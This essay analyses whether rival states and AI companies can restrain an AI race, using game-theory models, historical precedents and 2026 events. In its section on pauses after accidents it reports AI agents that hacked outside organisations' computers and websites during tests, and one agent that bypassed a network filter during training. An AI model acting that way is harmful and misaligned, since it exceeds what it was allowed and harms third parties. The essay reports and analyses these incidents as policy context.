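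The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but without inspections neither side could check whether the other was complying.

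The chemical treaty fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. Most chemical plants hold commercial secrets but few military ones, and the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment or restrict where inspectors go. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for because a small laboratory can make them, often with the same equipment it would use for vaccines. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets without catching cheats.

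However, the argument implies that rivals would not agree to ban biological weapons, and they did. The United States gave up little by signing, because it already had nuclear weapons and had decided that it did not need biological ones as well. A government that planned to cheat also gave up little. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the agreement's wording suggests. The chemical weapons treaty may also have another explanation, because states completed it just after the Cold War, when they had less to fear from one another.

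### When scientists hold back

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists were not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US government issued similar rules the next year, then relaxed them as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

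As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. It was short and affected few laboratories, most of which depended on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Asilomar did much less to restrain governments. Soviet biologists attended, but their country was already using the new methods in secret weapons research, and the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

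Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. Nobody has shown that a cloned human exists, even though the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations managed only a non-binding declaration. But there was little to gain from cloning babies, since infertile couples had better options and the failure rate would be appalling in humans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

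Editing an embryo's genes is more tempting, because it might prevent disease, and the changes pass to later generations. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create a child this way until it was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had tried to edit to protect them from HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but nobody stopped him.

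Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime. A Russian biologist who had announced similar plans did not carry them out. The norm survived its first known breach, partly because China was willing to punish its own citizen. But in 2025 new American companies announced plans to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, while professional societies called for a ten-year ban on using it to create children.

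### Tempting technologies that few pursued

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that such restraint is more common than people assume. Grace's list of technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite an apparent incentive to pursue them includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Grace found human genetic modification especially striking because countries have barely pursued it, even without any treaty between them, although it might make their populations more competitive.

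The list disproves the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. It is weaker evidence that rivals can stop an important technology, because in many of the examples the restraint was only partial. France came to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power while other countries turned against it, and farmers in the Americas grow genetically modified crops on a huge scale. Both technologies also have substitutes, so a country that does without them pays more for energy or food but does not leave itself defenseless against a rival.

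The most serious objection is that AI offers more than almost anything on the list. Edited embryos would take decades to grow into workers or soldiers, whereas an AI system can earn money within weeks of its release, and governments expect military uses as well. Grace replies that a technology is only tempting if it benefits those who build it. If advanced AI were likely to escape its makers' control, racing to build it would be a mistake, whatever a rival did.

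This reply depends on people believing in the danger before they build the technology. The makers of the first atomic bomb did not wait for an agreement, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and most of them carried on after it became clear that Germany had none. States held back from using the bomb and agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty later, after the world had seen what it did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

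## Game models of a race to build advanced AI

Rivals will hold back from building a dangerous technology only if they fear it enough, and a small model can show how much fear that takes. Suppose two states or companies can each race to build advanced AI or pause. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone and nothing goes wrong, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 2.

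Racing can also end in disaster, such as a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests and people cannot stop or correct it. The probability of disaster is 15 percent if one side races and 30 percent if both do. A disaster replaces each side's payoff with a loss of *L*. A lone racer therefore expects 0.85 × 4 − 0.15*L*, or 3.4 − 0.15*L*, and its rival expects 0.85 − 0.15*L*. If both race, each expects 1.4 − 0.3*L*.

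| Loss in a disaster (*L*) | Race alone | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Both pause | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 2.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| 5 | 2.65 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 3 | Pausing is always best |

Racing alone beats a joint pause only if *L* is below 2.67. If the rival is racing, racing too beats pausing only if *L* is below 3.67. Between these values the game is a stag hunt, and each side should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is at least 3.67 − *L*. The required chance falls from 67 percent when *L* is 3 to 17 percent when *L* is 3.5.

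Small changes in the assumptions can produce a different game. Each result below comes from changing one assumption in the example with *L* = 3.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Risks of 10% and 20% instead of 15% and 30% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Risks of 20% and 40% | Pausing is always best |
| A lone racer gets 5 instead of 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The rival of a lone racer gets 2 instead of 1 | Pausing is always best |
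| A second racer adds no further risk | Stag hunt, but each side must be 94% sure of the other |

The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks *L* is 1 and the other thinks it is 5, the first will race and the second will pause, whatever each expects the other to do. Making the second side more worried would not bring about a joint pause, because that depends on the side that worries less.

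### Cutting corners on safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, presented the earliest formal model of an AI race. In the model, rival teams choose how careful to be, and each is tempted to take less care because caution slows it down. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model showed that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely.

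In a simplified version with two teams, each team has a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the higher capability minus caution wins. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's caution. The winner gets 1 if disaster is avoided and 0 if it isn't, and the loser gets 0 either way.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a caution of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, each lowers its caution to get ahead of the other, until the team behind has none left. The leader can then stay ahead only if its caution is no greater than its lead in capability. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67 percent.

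The risk falls if losing is less bad. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the loser of a safe race gets 0.5 instead of nothing. The leader can then raise its caution from 0.3 to 0.6. The other team would have to cut its caution to 0.3 to overtake, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.3, the same as it gets by accepting second place (0.6 × 0.5).

More competitors can also make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of disaster if one of the firms succeeds. Beyond a critical market size, firms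 race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### A leader and a laggard

In the model that Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, states choose between racing and a moratorium instead of choosing how careful to be. Its four variables are the leader's head start, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, and technological uncertainty. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins, a risk that a state avoids taking by pausing.

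Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, a race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and in Safe Harmony both pause.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how much the head start matters. The following figures assume that the winner takes all and that uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). The harm from a catastrophe is measured in multiples of the benefit of winning safely.

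| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 95% | – | – | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A leader that is 95 percent sure of winning has no reason to take risks. But if the leader pauses, a laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent by racing, which is worth the danger if it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 3.9 on the model's scale. A big lead therefore makes the leader more cautious but not the laggard.

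Greater technological uncertainty makes pausing easier because racing does less to improve a state's chance of winning. When neither state has a lead and uncertainty is doubled, the Trust world begins at a cost of 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 2.2. The uncertainty variable measures how much luck determines which state builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it.

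The 15 percent is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. But those researchers were judging the danger of advanced AI in general, and the figure in the model should include only the danger that racing adds. A moratorium that removed only a third of the risk would be much less attractive. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

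### Pacing instead of stopping

A company can also slow down without stopping, so that safety research and institutions can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September, models this option with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is above that level, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

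Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. A firm that slows from 1 to 0.5 on its own loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth per unit of time. If its rival also slows down, it regains 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so its net loss is 0.5. When the risk of disaster per unit of time is between 0.5 and 1, slowing down is therefore worthwhile if both firms do it, but not if one does it alone.

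In general, if the risk is the same at every point above the safe level, the two cut-offs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Racing is the only equilibrium | Both are equilibria | Pacing is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risk below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Risk below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

(The table compares racing in all circumstances with the authors' pacing strategy. It leaves out more complicated equilibria.)

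In this model, faster safety progress discourages racing. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets firms keep pace with safety while giving up less growth, and the second effect is stronger. With a risk of 0.3, firms race if *g* is 0.5 and keep pace with safety if it is 0.9. Patience also discourages racing when the risk grows with the distance above the safe level, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers that come later in a race.

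Pacing works only if it starts before capabilities are far above the safe level. After that, the leading firm keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to disaster while waiting for safety to catch up.

Supporters of racing would probably first dispute the assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed. Many of them believe that researchers need the most advanced systems to learn how to make such systems safe. If so, slowing capabilities would slow safety too, and pacing would give less protection than it does in the model. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

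### Hidden progress and doubtful rivals

AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. When Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between development and release to their model, pacing became harder to sustain. A firm can secretly break the agreement, and by the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead it can keep.

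Pacing can survive a longer delay when the risk is higher. With *g* = 0.5, the same α and β, and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula implies that pacing fails at a risk of 0.6 if a cheat can secretly build a lead that raises its profits by about 9 percent. That threshold rises to about 30 percent at a risk of 0.75 and about 84 percent at 0.9. At a risk of 1 or more, no delay is long enough to make cheating worthwhile. Below 0.5, pacing fails even with hardly any delay.

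This is why Fudenberg and Koh see a use for outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on systems it has not yet released. Their advice is compatible with the 2016 result that information makes a race more dangerous, because competitors can use information differently in the two models. In the 2016 model, each team chooses its level of caution once, so it can use news about a rival only to decide how much caution to give up, whereas a firm in the later model can respond to cheating, and quick detection makes cheating less attractive.

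Even then, transparency can backfire. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a finite point, though usually later than a monopolist would. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow in time.

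In another version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At a middle level of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then make the outcome worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

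### Whether a decisive prize makes racing rational

The main argument for racing is that the prize is too big to leave to a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this argument before criticising it. The argument assumes that AGI could arrive soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

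If the prize is decisive, the argument is strong. Suppose that in the first example a lone racer gets 10 instead of 4 and its rival gets −5 instead of 1, because the winner can dictate terms. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma until *L* reaches 36.7, instead of 2.67. If only the winner's prize grows and the loser still gets 1, the game is chicken for any *L* between 3.67 and 36.7, with each side wanting to race only if the other doesn't. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a model in which each side gains by moving first to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment despite acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically.

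*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, and argues that this makes racing more dangerous. A state that expects its rival to gain total superiority has a reason to attack before that happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. An AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it. And whoever commanded such a system could seize power at home, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

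*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make holding back best in every case, but the paper's text rules that out.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least about an 11 percent chance that its rival will. This optimistic result depends almost entirely on the value of 10 for mutual restraint. If that value were 3, the threshold would be 50 percent.

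Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state races despite knowing the danger. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will build it. Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement can lower the 20 percent chance. Even imperfect inspections would be enough if they brought the risk of being overtaken below the risk of going ahead. They think inspectors could spot a superintelligence project because it would need enormous data centres, although they admit this could change if developers learn to spread the work over many smaller sites.

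Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage. A slightly better AI system may not let one state dominate another that has the previous version. The state that is behind can copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work. Racing also makes a rival more likely to race, so the fear that a rival will race can be self-fulfilling.

The paper's payoffs, however, do not fully support its conclusion. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint gives each side 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. It then lowers mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore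 still the better bet if the state has any doubt that its rival will hold back. The game would be a stag hunt only if racing alone were worth less than 3. At 2.5, for example, a state should hold back if it is at least 67 percent sure that its rival will. The paper does say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that extinction might be much worse than its numbers suggest.

### What the mathematics leaves open

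In all the models, it follows mathematically that a big enough shared danger can make restraint an equilibrium, even between selfish rivals. But in a stag hunt, or in the middle range of the pacing model, rivals who expect a race will still race. Whether AI development is such a game depends on payoffs that the modellers chose. Roussel and colleagues mention a 2026 model by Lisa Abraham and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation that allows for both views, depending partly on what states believe about the costs and timing of AGI.

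The outcome in these models depends mostly on four quantities: how dangerous each side thinks racing is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead the leader is, and how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. Nobody has measured the first two, and informed people disagree enormously about them. Leads are easier to estimate, at least for systems that companies have released. Of the four, governments and companies can most directly change the last, by allowing inspections, but seeing each other's work won't make an agreement hold if one side thinks the danger is small.

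Developers' public statements are some evidence about their payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh note that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. A player in a stag hunt would have this preference, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who prefers a joint pause to a joint race and would have good reason to say so while planning to keep developing as the others paused.

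States and companies also contain people with different interests, so neither is a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government facing an election every four years may choose the policy that helps it win, even if another would be better for the country. Similarly, a chief executive may want to slow down when the company's investors don't.

### Repetition, damage and warning

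Countries have many chances to respond to one another on climate change. If one breaks a promise this year, the others can retaliate next year, before the breach has done much damage. A race to build advanced AI may not allow this. In the first example with *L* = 1, a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation could sustain a joint pause if each round had just a 12 percent chance of being followed by another. But if the first side to break away wins for good, or causes a disaster that nobody survives, there is no later round in which to retaliate.

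Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues on similar grounds that AI development does not meet the conditions of the folk theorem, so repeated interaction cannot sustain cooperation. The paper also includes an index that rates governing transformative AI as orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons. That ranking deserves little weight because it depends on judgments about how severe each obstacle is, and because Dasdan describes the paper as preliminary and written with AI assistance.

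Some of the differences make AI the easier problem.

| | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Builds up over decades | Could be sudden and final |
| Reward for defecting alone | Cheaper energy | Possibly a lasting lead over everyone else |
| Who suffers from one player's defection | Mostly other countries | The defector as well |
| Players who matter most | Dozens of countries | A few companies and states |

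The models can produce a stag hunt because a company that loses control of its AI may be the first victim. Cooperation is also easier when few companies are racing, as it was for small groups in Olson's theory and in the laboratory. But no one knows at what point an AI system would escape control, and cooperation collapsed in experiments where players were similarly unsure of the threshold.

AI probably offers some chance to learn, because companies release one system after another. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the risks are not "one-shot" and could arise at many stages, including long after the first AGI. A smaller failure could therefore change people's minds before a fatal one occurs.

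Roussel and colleagues think this is already happening. They cite unpredictable behaviour by AI systems, growing agreement among scientists about the problem of control, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. They also cite government action, such as President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Public worry shows only that the perceived danger is rising, but the game also depends on what governments think they would gain by winning.

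A warning can change the game if the prize is modest. Suppose that *L* is 3 and an accident convinces both sides that the risk is 15 percent instead of 10 if one side races alone, and 30 percent instead of 20 if both race. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, and a joint pause is possible. If the prize for racing alone were 10 instead of 4, the same accident would lower a lone racer's expected payoff from 8.7 to 8.05, still far more than the 3 from a joint pause, and both sides would keep racing.

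## What AI companies and governments have agreed so far

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed accidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies paused some of their work in response. Governments also began to talk, but none of the main steps taken in 2026 limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

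| Step in 2026 | What it asks for | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised safety policy, February | A pause in some circumstances | Yes |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, August and September | Nothing lasting, since each company decides when to resume | No |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, September | Access to the company | No |
| Outside evaluators inside OpenAI, September | The same | OpenAI promised to match Anthropic |
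| White House accord, September | Internal controls and outside audits | No |
| US–China agreement, September | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Both must take part |

None of these steps carries a legal penalty of its own.

### Promises about slowing down

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would stop training more powerful systems if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this promise in a new version of its safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

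If every company adopted Anthropic's condition of having a significant lead, at most one would ever have to pause, because two companies can't both have such a lead. In a close race, none would have to. An "I will if you will" pledge is different because two companies can both keep it. The old promise had a weakness too, because a company might well have broken it once its rivals overtook it.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter released in July, was not binding. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and did so unilaterally.

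Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit his company to anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

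Altman's reply resembles that of a conditional cooperator, but admitting evaluators does little to slow a company down. Neither company promised to develop its systems more slowly, which would be a greater sacrifice. The essay left slowing down to joint action.

### Pauses after accidents

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model tries things and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

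Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping most work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that by then OpenAI had also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

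Both companies acted alone and set no conditions for their rivals. Doing so can be in a company's own interest, because a company whose agents break into strangers' computers risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Suppose each week of delay costs the company 1 and an accident would cost it 100. If a two-week pause to improve its controls lowers the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 2 percent, the pause costs 2 and saves 3 on average, whatever its rivals do. A six-month pause would cost 26 and save at most 5.

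The pauses therefore show that companies will stop briefly to fix a problem that threatens them directly, but are weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay for everyone's benefit.

### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

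An auditor can tell a board whether the company follows its own rules. The company can pass such an audit even if its rules are lax, and following strict rules may not stop it from racing its competitors.

The strongest obligations come from ordinary legislation. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but neither law requires competitors to slow down together.

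### What the United States and China agreed in September

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
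| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | The two sides will set up a communication channel | The same |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement and the notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent* (2026), both used "AI". In both governments' accounts, the two sides commit to talk and to set up an AI safety channel, but neither account includes a limit on what either side may build.

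They also leave the channel's purpose vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

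The researcher Christopher LaRoche described a case where such a channel could matter. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government would assure the second that it had not ordered an attack. Neither would want to start a conflict by mistake, so this is closer to a coordination problem than a prisoner's dilemma, and talking can help. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the first government would need to offer evidence, such as the agents' activity logs. It might not want to hand over records that reveal how its systems work.

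### What happened in November

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade talks, the Chinese news outlet Yicai reported. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, so the September dialogue was the first only under this arrangement.

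In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next round to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods is a modest aim, but it may suit rivals, since each gains if the other's systems are less likely to go wrong.

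Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

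Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI did not appear in any written statement after their meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new agreement covers far more decisions but is less formal.

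Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and the Chinese government had objected.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the officials' dialogue that both sides had promised for November. United Daily News reported that they had set the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still listed it as due that month. Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place or what resulted from it.

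### The case against slowing down

The most common objection is that if American companies slow down, China will take the lead. This is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A two-week pause would use up about 7 percent of such a lead, and a year-long pause would use up all of it. The gaps between leading American companies are often much shorter, so each company may fear the others more than it fears China.

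The objection is weaker against a joint slowdown, in which Chinese developers would slow down too. But few people expect one soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thought Trump was more willing to hold talks because he was confident in America's lead.

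The same lead may make China less willing to accept limits. Bessent has said China's own chips are probably many years behind, so China could see a joint slowdown as a way to keep it in second place. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan described the American aim as managing risks together while keeping the technological advantage.

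A second objection is that pacing protects the companies already in front. If outside testing costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on testing, while one with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California did with the strictest parts of its law. The complaint that an agreed pace would lock in the companies' current rankings is harder to answer. Companies that agree among themselves to delay their products also resemble a cartel, and could face antitrust lawsuits unless a government approves the arrangement.

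Trump's refusal may be the largest obstacle in practice, since without the federal government nobody can approve such an agreement or punish American companies that break it. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said people had to watch it and be careful. The day after the summit he said, "Whoever wins SI wins." If he believes this, even a serious accident might not change his mind because the prize is so large, as in the last example of the previous section.

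Yet Trump has not ruled out all cooperation. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that the talks with China began at Trump's direction. The American position seems to be that rivals can cooperate to prevent accidents and misunderstandings while each develops AI as fast as it can.

### What polls find

Polls have found majorities for slowing AI since 2023, though the size of the majority depends on the question. (The table paraphrases the questions.)

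| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Support or oppose a pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, US voters, 2023 | Slow down or speed up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| YouGov for ControlAI, UK, 2025 | A ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% support |
| Gallup, US, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
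| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

The 64 percent in the last poll combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe, so it does not show majority support for a permanent ban. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for limits on AI, and the AI Policy Institute favours regulation, so all three had an interest in the results. In spring 2023, YouGov used different wordings from Rethink Priorities and found noticeably more support for a pause, at 58 to 61 percent.

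None of these questions covered what people would want if China did not slow down. In the Gallup survey, about four in five Americans also thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people may therefore support a slowdown only if rivals join in, which is the position several company leaders have taken. All five polls were taken before the break-ins of 2026, which could have changed people's views.

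A few politicians support restrictions on advanced AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

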